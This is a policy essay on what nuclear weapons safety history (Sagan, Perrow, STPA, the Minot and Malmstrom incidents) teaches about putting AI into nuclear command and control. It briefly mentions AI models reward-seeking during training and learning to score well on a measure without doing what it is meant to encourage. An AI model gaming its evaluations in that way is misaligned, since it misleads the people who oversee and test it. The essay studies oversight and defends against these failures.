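Nuclear units inspect themselves, but outsiders also check them. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a part of the Pentagon outside the units' chain of command, oversees surety inspections for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and visits units to assess how they run the PRP. AI companies had no real equivalent until late 2026, when two of them let outside evaluators work on their premises.

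The case for examining how an AI component was trained resembles the case for a background investigation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is training a model or using it internally. On-site evaluators could see how a model was graded and whether its behavior changed during training. A reviewer would need this information to look for reward-seeking.

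In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what METR publishes, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require the removal of certain sensitive findings.

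In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence had been redacted, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

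OpenAI's program is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The program's rules include cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest disclosures, which serve a purpose similar to the Air Force's limits on developers hiring former verifiers. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the arrangement as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

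These evaluators partly resemble nuclear inspectors. They have the expertise and see far more than an outside tester does. But they work under agreements that the companies negotiated, whereas an Air Force unit cannot choose its inspectors' questions or redact their evidence. The evaluators' findings also do not take a model out of service.

A military buyer could close some of that gap by contract. It could insist that government reviewers with security clearances read the full reports, since Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep information from other AI developers. The evaluators should also examine the version that the military will run, after any training on classified documents.

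## Looking for accidents that no single component causes

Embedded evaluators examine one model at a time, and most checks on nuclear systems also focus on a single component or safeguard. Some accidents happen even when every component would pass its checks, because the components interact in ways nobody planned. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether organizations can prevent such accidents, and US nuclear forces became one of their main test cases.

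### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. In *Accidents, Normal*, he counts four failures there, one of them in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the core melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

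Perrow traces such accidents to two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily understand. Feedback loops, parts that serve several functions and instruments that show conditions only indirectly all increase this complexity. A system is tightly coupled if its steps follow quickly in a fixed order, with little slack and no easy substitute for a missing part. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can take over a class and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Perrow places nuclear weapons accidents and military early warning among the systems with both properties.

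In a complex, tightly coupled system, small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow calls the resulting accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though they may be very rare. If such accidents could kill hundreds of people at once, he wants society to abandon the system, shrink it, or redesign it to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

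Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow notes in *Normal Accidents* that tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a more direct case at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

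### The high-reliability school

Other researchers studied organizations that seemed to avoid the accidents Perrow predicted. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) draws on time the researchers spent aboard US aircraft carriers, where young crews launch and land jets on a short, moving deck. The ships perform well even though almost the whole crew changes every 40 months or so. The researchers credit constant retraining, which makes a carrier resemble "one gigantic school", and a rule that lets even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck halt flights without being punished for a mistaken call.

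From such cases, the high-reliability school derived four conditions for safe operation:

- Leaders give safety and performance high priority, and the whole organization agrees on both.
- People on the spot can act on their own judgment within a shared culture and a clear chain of command.
- The organization learns from accidents and near misses, and uses simulations to learn about accidents it cannot afford to have.
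- Equipment and people back each other up.

Dulac and colleagues object that these organizations are safe largely because they are not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. The sailor also has authority only to stop a landing, not to order one. An officer watching for a missile attack has no equally safe choice, because stopping a real warning could be as disastrous as passing on a false one.

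### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly secret records of US nuclear operations. He chose a case that should have favored the high-reliability school, since nuclear forces had disciplined personnel, generous budgets and strong reasons to avoid an accident. If dangerous interactions occurred even there, other organizations should expect them too.

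Sagan summarizes several of the findings in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. At the start of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then launched the tenth across the Pacific in a test scheduled before the crisis. None of the people responsible had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the test for an attack.

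On October 28, the North American Air Defense Command received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape simulating such an attack just as a satellite appeared in the same area. Officers realized the mistake only when no explosion followed.

In the third case, safeguards could have confirmed a false alarm. The radar station at Thule, Greenland, scanned for Soviet missiles, but if its link went dead, commanders would not know whether the equipment had failed or an attack had begun. The air defense command therefore installed sensors there to detect a nuclear explosion, and Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 armed with hydrogen bombs circling overhead to report on the station. If the B-52 had crashed into the station and a bomb had exploded, the radar link would have gone dead, the sensors would have detected an explosion and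 the bomber's crew would have stopped answering. All three would have pointed to an attack. Nobody at headquarters had thought of this. In 1968 a bomber on this mission did crash near Thule, though without a nuclear explosion.

Sagan also found that the military learned little from the incidents of 1962. It did not change the procedures involved, and commanders repeated several of the risky operations during a nuclear alert in October 1973. Superiors had an incentive to blame operators, which gave operators an incentive to hide mistakes. After the improvised launch arrangements at Malmstrom, someone altered the evidence before investigators could report it to higher authorities.

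Sagan concludes that the military managed its weapons less successfully than people knew, but more successfully than anyone should have expected (quoted on the blog page *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). He blames the inherent limits of organizations, not incompetence.

### When backups make things worse

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan responded with *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a paper on how extra guards could reduce security. An added guard might be a traitor, or the same cause might defeat several guards at once (common-mode error). Each guard might take less care because others are also watching (social shirking). Managers who feel safer might take bigger risks (overcompensation). The space shuttle Challenger is an example of overcompensation. Dulac and colleagues report that NASA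 approved its fatal cold-weather launch partly because each joint had a backup seal, but the backup failed too.

Suppose that each check on a warning misses a false alarm 1 time in 100, independently of the others. Suppose also that each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a wrongful response by itself, as the bomber at Thule might have. With *n* checks, the risk per false alarm is roughly

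(1/100)ⁿ + *n*/10,000.

With one check, the risk is about 1 percent, and with two it is 0.03 percent. A third leaves it almost unchanged, and a fourth raises it to 0.04 percent. Shirking and overcompensation would make extra checks even less useful. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security force with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent, but not how often real guards behave this way.

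### Damascus, September 1980

The explosion of a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, shows how quickly a small mistake can spread through a tightly coupled system.

1. **A worker drops a socket.** On the evening of September 18, maintenance workers in the silo found that they had forgotten to bring the right wrench. They used an unauthorized one that had been serving as a doorstop, according to Arkansas Online's *Titan II Missile Silo Explosion 09.19.1980* (2015). At about 6:30 p.m. its heavy socket came off and rolled from the work platform.
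2. **The socket pierces the missile.** It fell about 80 feet and made a hole in the first-stage fuel tank, as Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)* recounts.
3. **Fuel vapor fills the silo.** The Air Force evacuated the launch complex and called in specialists from Little Rock Air Force Base. Some 1,400 people in the surrounding area also had to leave.
4. **The vapor explodes.** At about 3 a.m. two technicians who had gone in to investigate were trying to get out when the vapor ignited. According to the Defense Department summary in The Broken Arrow Project's *September 19, 1980*, the explosion fatally injured one member of the team and hurt 21 others.
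5. **The warhead leaves the silo.** The blast threw the 740-ton silo door about 200 feet, by SlashGear's account, *How One Accident Blew Up A Nuclear Missile Silo In Arkansas*. It also ejected the nine-megaton warhead, which landed a short distance away without losing any radioactive material.

The system was clearly tightly coupled, because the missile's fuel and oxidizer ignited on contact and its tanks helped support the weight above them. The crew could not wait to deal with the leak. The interactions were less mysterious, since anyone could have foreseen that a tool might fall onto a thin-walled tank, and a tether or a cover over the gap could have prevented it. By Perrow's own definitions, Damascus looks more like a component failure in a tightly coupled system than a system accident.

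### How far the theory can be tested

Normal accident theory is hard to refute because it predicts that accidents will happen but not how often. In *Testing Organisation Man*, Craig, who is sympathetic to Sagan, observes that only an accidental nuclear war could fully confirm the theory, and that such a war might leave no survivors. Near misses fit both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. Sagan treats the Tampa alarm as a failure of the organization, but a defender of high reliability theory can point out that nobody fired a missile. Perrow himself concedes that Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not true system accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them.

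No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Kenneth Waltz, who debated Sagan in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that states have every incentive to take good care of their weapons. But by the 3/*n* rule, about 80 years without an accidental detonation rules out only a yearly risk above roughly 1 in 27, and even that assumes the risk stayed constant.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenges Perrow's pessimism more directly. In the 2011 critique, she and her two co-writers argue that he was wrong to treat redundancy as the only engineering remedy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, separate its parts or install an interlock. They don't have to predict every accident, since a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without knowing what might sink it. Sandia's engineers reached a similar conclusion when they stopped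 trying to predict how every circuit would behave in a fire.

In Leveson's view, accidents come from inadequate control of a system, often without any part failing. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal. The software treated it as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. A backup computer running the same program would have done the same. An analyst could have started from the safety constraint that the engines must keep running until the spacecraft reaches the surface, then looked for anything that might shut them off sooner.

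### The couplings that AI adds

AI can make separate sources of warning depend on each other. The United States looks for confirmation of an attack from two kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and ground radars, because few things can fool both in the same way. If one model interprets both feeds, or if two models trained on the same simulated attacks do, the same mistake could affect both interpretations even though the sensors are separate.

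AI can also produce advice faster than people can check it. If the planning assistant revises its options every 20 seconds and an officer needs two minutes to check a draft, the officer will always approve either an outdated version or one that nobody has checked.

Nuclear networks are also gaining new links to conventional ones. Hays writes that NC3, much of which still relies on analog technology, has to be modernized in a way that fits the Pentagon's broader effort to connect sensors and commanders across the services. On the conventional side, the Pentagon has already used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran, according to War on the Rocks.

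In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) considers such indirect links more dangerous than their distance from the launch order suggests. A model that analyzes images for a conventional unit, or a language model that helps write an intelligence assessment, can shape what a president believes without anyone at the top knowing AI was involved. An error could then pass from one system to the next, and officers under stress might trust the result because it came from a machine. Shanahan adds that AI agents, which act on their own across several networks, would make these effects harder to predict. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and no simulation can represent the whole NC3 enterprise in a real crisis.

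Shanahan also wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. That is hard to reconcile with Gen. Cotton's testimony, six months earlier, about adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture. Shanahan's description of language models as too brittle for such work may also soon be out of date. But the argument about indirect influence does not depend on models being brittle, because components that are each accurate can still mislead a commander in combination.

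### A chain in which nothing fails

In this invented example, the warning classifier gives each track a score from 0 to 1 and normally raises an alarm above 0.7. Political leaders have approved a lower threshold of 0.4 for crises, accepting ten times as many false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks.

1. During a tense week, a foreign research rocket takes off. The classifier gives the track a score of 0.5 and correctly labels it "not missile".
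2. A conventional air-defense network receives every score above 0.3, so that bases can protect their aircraft early. It displays the track as a possible launch, unconfirmed.
3. An air base follows its standing orders, moves its aircraft and reports that it is responding to a possible launch.
4. The planning assistant, which has to summarize all recent reports and cite each one, writes that both the air-defense network and an air base have reported a possible launch. Both citations are accurate.
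5. A duty officer opens the two reports and finds them genuine. The rules call for a higher threat level when two organizations report a possible launch, so the officer raises it.
6. The higher level switches the classifier to its crisis threshold. The rocket is still in flight, its score is still 0.5, and the label changes to "missile".
7. The assistant drafts strike options with a deadline. The President sees a missile label, a raised threat level and a base already moving its aircraft, all of which come from one ambiguous track.

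The software contains no bug, and no enemy has tampered with it. The alarm in step 6 falls within the false-alarm rate that leaders accepted, so a test of either model would have found nothing wrong. An event tree that started with that alarm could wrongly treat the air base's report as independent evidence.

SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) identifies human involvement in nuclear decisions as a key focus of discussion, but in this chain a human is involved and does the job properly. Existing law would not clearly help either. As Hays quotes it, the policy statement in section 1638 protects the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities and the need for positive human action to carry out an order, and the chain violates none of these.

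### Finding the chain with STPA

Leveson's method for finding such accidents in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps, and even a brief application of them shows the weak point in the example.

The analyst first defines the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to them. Here the loss is nuclear use in response to a false warning. The hazard is that one observation appears to have independent confirmation when it has none. The resulting safety constraint is that reports from the same observation must never count as separate confirmations. A full analysis would treat failure to respond to a real attack as another loss.

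Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system, what commands they give and what information comes back. The drawing for this example contains a loop in which the classifier's score affects the reports, the reports affect the threat level, and the threat level changes how the classifier labels the score. Separate diagrams of the classifier and the assistant would not show the loop.

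The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe, even if nothing has broken. STPA uses four standard possibilities, applied here to the command to raise the threat level.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | An attack is under way, but the classifier stays at its normal threshold and misses it |
| Someone gives it when it is unsafe | The officer raises the level because of two reports that come from one track |
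| It comes at the wrong time | The level rises while a track is in view, and the label changes without new evidence |
| It stays in force too long | The level remains high after the reports prove wrong, and false alarms continue at ten times the normal rate |

Finally, the analyst asks why each unsafe command might occur. STPA pays particular attention to process models, meaning what a person or program assumes about the system it controls. The officer believes the two reports are independent because the summary doesn't show where they came from.

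The analysis leads to requirements that engineers can specify and verify without knowing how either model works. Every report should carry an identifier for the original observation, and a conventional program should count observations instead of reports. Lowering the threshold should not relabel a track already in view unless new sensor data arrive, and the display should show officers when a label has changed because of the threshold. Shanahan's proposal to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments used in nuclear planning would help less here, because an officer who knew that an AI wrote the summary would still not know that both reports came from one track.

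STPA produces no probabilities, so it cannot show that a system meets a numerical limit. It would also miss the loop if the analyst did not know that the air-defense network received the classifier's scores, because the analyst would leave that link out of the drawing. A learned component has no process model that an analyst can read, so the analyst has to consider what would happen if the planning assistant misunderstood almost anything.

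Perrow's warning about safety devices applies to the remedies too. If the new program mistakenly gave two real missiles the same identifier, it could hide confirmation of an attack. The reviewer should therefore repeat the analysis with the remedies included, and again whenever someone connects another system.

### Whether AI could loosen the coupling

AI could also make nuclear systems less prone to such accidents. The Federation of American Scientists proposal notes that AI could process large amounts of satellite, radar and other intelligence data, giving decision-makers more time. In Perrow's terms, this extra time is slack, which loosens coupling as long as planners do not fill it with new tasks.

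AI could catch some errors that conventional programs miss. If the air base's report arrived without an identifier, a language model might use the time and location to match it to the air-defense report of the same track. The model could then flag the match for an officer to check, but would have no power to confirm an attack or cancel a warning. Testing would still need to show how often the model mistakes separate tracks for duplicates, which could delay a proper response, and whether officers stop looking for duplicate reports themselves.

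The case for AI is stronger where the surrounding work already has slack, as in predictive maintenance, which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* identifies as an area of opportunity. The case is weakest for the warning classifier when a country plans to launch its missiles before incoming warheads arrive.

Governments could relax that time limit without changing any software. The Arms Control Association recommends moving away from postures that call for prompt nuclear retaliation. If a president could safely wait for an explosion to confirm an attack, the chain of events that began with the research rocket would end when no explosion came.

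## Keeping safety standards from decaying

Safeguards such as interlocks, report identifiers and separate sensors work only while people maintain them and follow their procedures. In August 2007 the Air Force discovered serious lapses in following such procedures at two bomber bases that usually passed their inspections.

### Six warheads nobody missed

The Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana after technicians removed their nuclear warheads. Each B-52 carried two pylons of six missiles. Missiles with and without warheads look the same from outside, and Minot kept both kinds in the same shelters. On August 29, a crew towed out a pylon that still had its six warheads, each roughly ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

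The loaded bomber stood at Minot overnight without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require. The next day it flew about 1,400 miles to Barksdale and stood there for another nine hours until a crew checked the missiles before towing them away, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. By then the warheads had been missing for more than 36 hours without anyone noticing, as the chairman noted in the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

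Raaberg (2007), in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, found that the error began when maintenance staff swapped one pylon for another in the schedule without telling everyone concerned. The munitions squadron had a signed weekly schedule, but its supervisors worked from informal slides that still listed the old pylon. The table combines Raaberg's account of what followed with the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008).

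| Check | What should have happened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the shelter | Two people read the payload label on every missile, by flashlight, which takes about 45 minutes | The pylon was on its way out after about 22 minutes |
| Signs | A pylon without warheads has a paper sign on each side | The nuclear pylon had no signs, and nobody asked why |
| Towing | The driver verifies the payload before hooking up the trailer | Neither driver did |
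| A warning by phone | The handling section resolves any doubt before the pylon moves | A maintenance supervisor said the pylon was not ready; her colleague trusted another schedule and never called back |
| Munitions control | The controller confirms each pylon's status before it moves | Nobody had trained the controller to do this, although the tracking software correctly showed the warheads |
| Acceptance at the aircraft | The crew chief verifies the payloads | The crew chief did not |
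| Preflight inspection | The radar navigator checks all 12 missiles | The navigator checked one, on the pylon without warheads |
| Aircraft forms | The aircraft commander confirms that they record a full weapons check | The commander did not |

Five of these checks required someone to find out what was in the missiles. All five failed because everyone believed the load was harmless. Raaberg summarized the scheduling failure as "too much trust and no verification".

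Some of the shortcuts had become routine. The Defense Science Board found that Minot's crews had begun hooking up trailers while colleagues were still checking the shelter. Some crew members did not think that "verify" meant they had to look. Earlier crews had marked harmless pylons with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 crews used only a sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signature and a serial number check each time bomber weapons changed hands, though it kept that rule for missile warheads.

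Raaberg judged that Minot's aircrews, whom an experienced navigator had trained for these flights, would have found the warheads, and that Barksdale's maintenance staff would have caught the scheduling error. But Minot's maintenance staff prepared the load and a Barksdale crew flew it. A single grade for either base would have hidden the difference in quality between its aircrews and its maintenance staff.

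### Whether the layers held

At the Senate hearing, Lt. Gen. Daniel Darnell said that there was never an unsafe condition, that the weapons were never armed, and that they were always in the hands of American airmen. Raaberg's report supports the claim that the weapons were never armed, since the crew could not have armed or launched the missiles. When asked, Darnell said the pilots did not know what they were carrying.

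The crew could have jettisoned the missiles in an emergency, so senators asked whether a crash might have scattered plutonium. Senator Carl Levin, the chairman, pointed to the 1966 accident in Spain. The Air Force replied that dispersal was virtually impossible unless the W80 warhead's conventional explosive detonated, and that this explosive resists fire and impact. The bombs in Spain had a more sensitive explosive, so Levin's comparison overstated the risk. But Darnell later conceded in writing that there was a very small chance, "albeit not zero", of a release if an accident crushed or punctured the warhead.

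The Air Force was right about detonation, because the safety features built into the warheads did not depend on anyone knowing the warheads were there. But nearly every layer of protection that depended on people failed, including the guards who would have kept a thief or saboteur away, so the critics were right about custody. The incident therefore supports the Energy Department's ranking of engineered safeguards above administrative ones.

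### Taiwan, the reviews and the dismissals

The US military had already made another mistake in 2006, when it sent Taiwan four nose-cone assemblies for Minuteman missiles instead of the helicopter batteries Taiwan had ordered. The assemblies contained electrical fuzes but no nuclear material, and American officials did not recognize the mistake until March 2008.

Adm. Kirkland Donald, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, investigated the shipment. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said that the shipment, like the Minot incident, resulted from a gradual erosion of nuclear standards and weak oversight by Air Force leaders. Air Force Secretary Michael Wynne and Chief of Staff Gen. Michael Moseley resigned at Gates's request on June 5, 2008. After Minot, the Air Force had already removed seven leaders, including a wing commander, and temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties.

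Gates also appointed the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, led by James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary. Its first report, *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), found that no command "owned" the nuclear mission. Officers who started in missiles were expected to spend the rest of their careers in space operations, so few with missile experience remained in the middle and senior ranks. The panel wanted one command to be responsible for the nuclear forces, and in October 2008 the Air Force announced the creation of Global Strike Command, according to The Black Vault.

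The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticized the Schlesinger panel for promoting nuclear deterrence instead of concentrating on fixing the problems. Gates had invited this by asking the panel to bolster international understanding of the deterrent's credibility. The criticism is a reason to discount the panel's views on policy, but not its findings on training and expertise, which agree with Raaberg's.

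The Defense Science Board measured the loss of prestige by the rank of the most senior person whose main daily concern was nuclear weapons. On the Air Force's headquarters staff, that person was a two-star general in 1990 and a colonel in 2007. Bomber and weapons crews estimated that they spent 5 to 20 percent of their time on the nuclear mission. New B-52 crews trained for it in a single simulator session. Raaberg found that the crew who flew the warheads to Barksdale had never touched a real cruise missile of either type.

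The Board quotes a 1995 advisory committee's warning that the bomber force still had plenty of nuclear experience but would soon lose it unless someone deliberately renewed it. Gen. Larry Welch, who led the Board's investigation, told senators that the military had corrected each earlier deficiency, but that the corrections did not last once attention faded.

### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. Agents investigating illegal drugs, rather than inspectors, discovered the cheating when they found test answers on officers' phones.

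By March, investigators had implicated 100 officers at a wing with roughly 200 missile crew members, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). They cleared nine. The main inquiry had by then substantiated 79 cases. According to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, 71 of those officers had sent or received test material, three had asked for it without getting it, and five had known about the cheating and said nothing. The Air Force removed nine leaders, and the wing commander resigned.

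Few officers had needed the answers to pass. The passing score was 90 percent, but commanders expected 100, and in some cases promotion depended on the scores alone. When the Air Force retested its missile crews, 97 of the first 100 officers passed, a rate that Air Force Global Strike Command reported was in line with the historical average. The tests could apparently still identify officers who fell below the standard, but scores above it no longer measured competence.

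A simple calculation could have raised suspicion by showing how unlikely it was for nearly everyone in a squadron to score 100 month after month. Officers took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions. An officer with a 95 percent chance of answering each question correctly would have had about a 21 percent chance (0.95³⁰) of a perfect score on one test, and about a 1 percent chance of three perfect scores in the same month. Even an officer who was right 99 percent of the time would have had a perfect month only about 40 percent of the time.

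It is less clear how far the cheating spread. The Air Force said it found no evidence of cheating at the other two missile bases. But it had mainly asked crews there to report what they knew, and it did not search their phones unless evidence led to them, as reporters pointed out at the briefing. In the investigators' survey, 60.2 percent of respondents agreed to some extent that their squadron's leaders knew of improper behavior, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*. The investigation also found evidence that instructors at the initial training base had led students to expect help on tests. The lack of proof at the other two bases is therefore weak evidence that their crews were honest.

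Officials again said that the weapons had never been at risk. Gen. Stephen Wilson of Global Strike Command argued that the missile force relies on redundancy, standard procedures and teamwork, not on each officer being perfect. That is a reasonable defense of the launch system, but it also undermines the case for having demanded perfect scores.

### What the reforms changed

The response to Minot may have contributed to the cheating at Malmstrom. *A year later* (Lowther, 2015), written by a member of one of the investigating teams, describes a sequence in which staff cuts led to mistakes, mistakes led to tougher inspections, and the inspections put more pressure on overworked crews. This explanation relies largely on what officers told Lowther, but others had noticed the burden earlier. In 2011, about three and a half years after Minot, the Defense Science Board reviewed the Air Force's reforms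 and found progress but also serious remaining problems. It recommended fewer inspections (Kristensen, *Defense Science Board*). The earliest signs of cheating that investigators found on the phones date from November of that year.

Five reports examined the missile force in 2014, including an internal Pentagon review led by Madelyn Creedon and Rear Adm. Peter Fanta and an outside review by Welch and John Harvey, a retired admiral. Welch and Harvey found officers driving up to three hours to work in worn-out vehicles and serving in launch centers with long lists of overdue repairs. Many of the recommendations repeated ones from the previous decade.

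The Air Force first made the monthly tests pass/fail, then replaced them with an extra session in a launch simulator, where crews could make mistakes without being taken off duty. It moved $160 million to the missile force, and Global Strike Command received funding for 1,102 more positions. When Lowther returned to the bases after a year, the Air Force had carried out or begun 98 percent of the recommendations from its own grassroots review. That figure doesn't measure whether the changes worked. Experienced officers also feared that new leaders would move the money and people elsewhere. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the Pentagon could still improve how it monitored progress on the 2014 recommendations.

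### Who keeps the skill

AI could recreate the conditions that led to the Minot incident, because it can make a skill seem unnecessary long before people can safely do without it. Suppose ten officers at a headquarters draft strike options by hand, and each serves there for three years. If the planning assistant takes over the drafting, three years later none of the ten officers then serving may ever have drafted a full set of options without it. The skill can disappear without anyone deciding to abandon it, because the replacements never needed it. Similarly, most of the people handling bomber weapons in 2007 had never served on nuclear alert.

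The loss also weakens the review of the AI's work. An officer who has never built a plan is less likely to notice that a draft omits an option. The headquarters would then depend on the assistant both to draft plans and, in effect, to check them.

Telling everyone to stay proficient is unlikely to work, because a task that is everyone's secondary duty soon gets little time. The Defense Science Board proposed that B-52 squadrons take turns working solely on the nuclear mission. Similarly, a headquarters could have one planning team at a time do real tasks without the assistant for several weeks. The team's drafts would also give reviewers something to compare with the assistant's. This takes staff time, which the AI was often bought to save, so the program office should include that time in the AI's cost.

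Prestige matters too. If ambitious officers see that promotion goes to those who build AI tools, few will want to specialize in working without them. The maintenance model raises the same issue among lower-ranking technicians, since experienced ones can often tell that something is wrong with a part before any sensor detects a problem. A named senior person should be responsible for maintaining these skills and have the power to protect the training time.

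### Who may stop a deployment

The supervisor who knew that the Minot pylon was not ready had no part in the decision to move it. She told a colleague, who consulted the tow team, and the team continued. Raaberg had no doubt that the supervisor would have stopped the move if her colleague had called back. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can halt flights, but the supervisor's warning at Minot was one of several opinions and did not halt the move.

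At least two kinds of people should have the right to stop the use of an AI component. A technician or duty officer should be able to take it out of use immediately, without first proving that it is wrong, provided the unit can carry on without it. A safety official outside the program office should be able to block a new version from entering service, and anyone who overrules that official should have to give a signed, written reason.

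Current policy instead puts speed first. In its January 9 AI strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. It lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" to eliminate, and it creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

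The case for speed has some merit. Slow approval can leave troops with outdated software, and many of the strategy's projects concern office work, intelligence and conventional fighting, where trying a tool and dropping it may do little harm. But the memorandum is addressed to the whole department, and its public text neither mentions nor exempts nuclear weapons. Section 1638 is a statute, so the board could not waive it. The surety standards are based on a presidential directive, so the board presumably could not waive those either. The Air Force's software manual contains most of the detailed rules that a learned component would have to meet, but neither a statute nor a presidential directive appears to protect it.

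Two of the strategy's measures could cause trouble even if nobody waives anything. The department will base future funding for AI capabilities mainly on how much people use them and how they affect the mission. An office that set the planning assistant aside whenever its drafts looked doubtful would lower the usage figure, just as an honest missile officer lowered a squadron's test scores. The department will also review the funding of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI", so a commander who wanted to practice with the AI switched off might have to defend the exercise's budget. Running each exercise twice, once with the AI and once without, would satisfy the rule and preserve the skill of working without AI.

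Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Air Force Safety Plan Focuses on Nukes, Space, and ACE* describes the Air Force Safety Center's plan for 2024 to 2027. The plan aims to strengthen nuclear surety with a better assessment program, an updated policy and an improved system for reporting "dull swords", which are nuclear safety problems too minor to count as accidents. The center also wants to use machine learning to find risks in safety data before they cause mishaps. It says that success must be judged by outcomes, not by "checking off milestones".

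The two policies can coexist if the center has the power to refuse nuclear uses of a model that another office wants to field in 30 days. The center's rewrite of the software manual would be a good place to state that power. Segura describes the rewrite as part of a wider effort to give commanders an accurate and timely picture of nuclear surety. That picture would help only if someone is free to act on the problems it reveals.

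### Signs of decay

The signs in the table are inferences from Minot and Malmstrom. They do not come from any official checklist for AI.

| Possible sign | Precedent | What an inspector could do |
|---|---|---|
| Checks take less time than the work requires | Crews removed the pylon in half the time a full check takes | Compare the length of each draft with the time the officer took to approve it |
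| Results are too good | Officers were expected to score 100 every month | Calculate how many perfect results chance and skill could produce |
| People work from an unofficial source | Slides replaced the signed schedule | Ask staff to show which files and settings they used that morning |
| Officers almost never reject the AI's output | Everyone at Minot trusted someone else's work | Plant known errors in practice drafts and count how many officers find |
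| Nobody can do the task unaided | The bomber crew had never handled a real missile | Pick an officer at random and switch the AI off |
| Reports of minor faults dry up | Fear of failure kept missile officers from admitting weaknesses | Compare the unit's reports with the system's own logs |
| The person responsible for safety has lost rank or gained other duties | A colonel held the role that a general once had | Compare the post with its description when the AI entered service |

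Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Practiced officers work faster, and a better model produces fewer drafts worth rejecting. The signs would also lose their value if commanders began grading units on them. Officers who knew that inspectors were timing their approvals could leave drafts open on the screen while they did something else. Models can likewise learn to score well on a measure without doing what it is meant to encourage.

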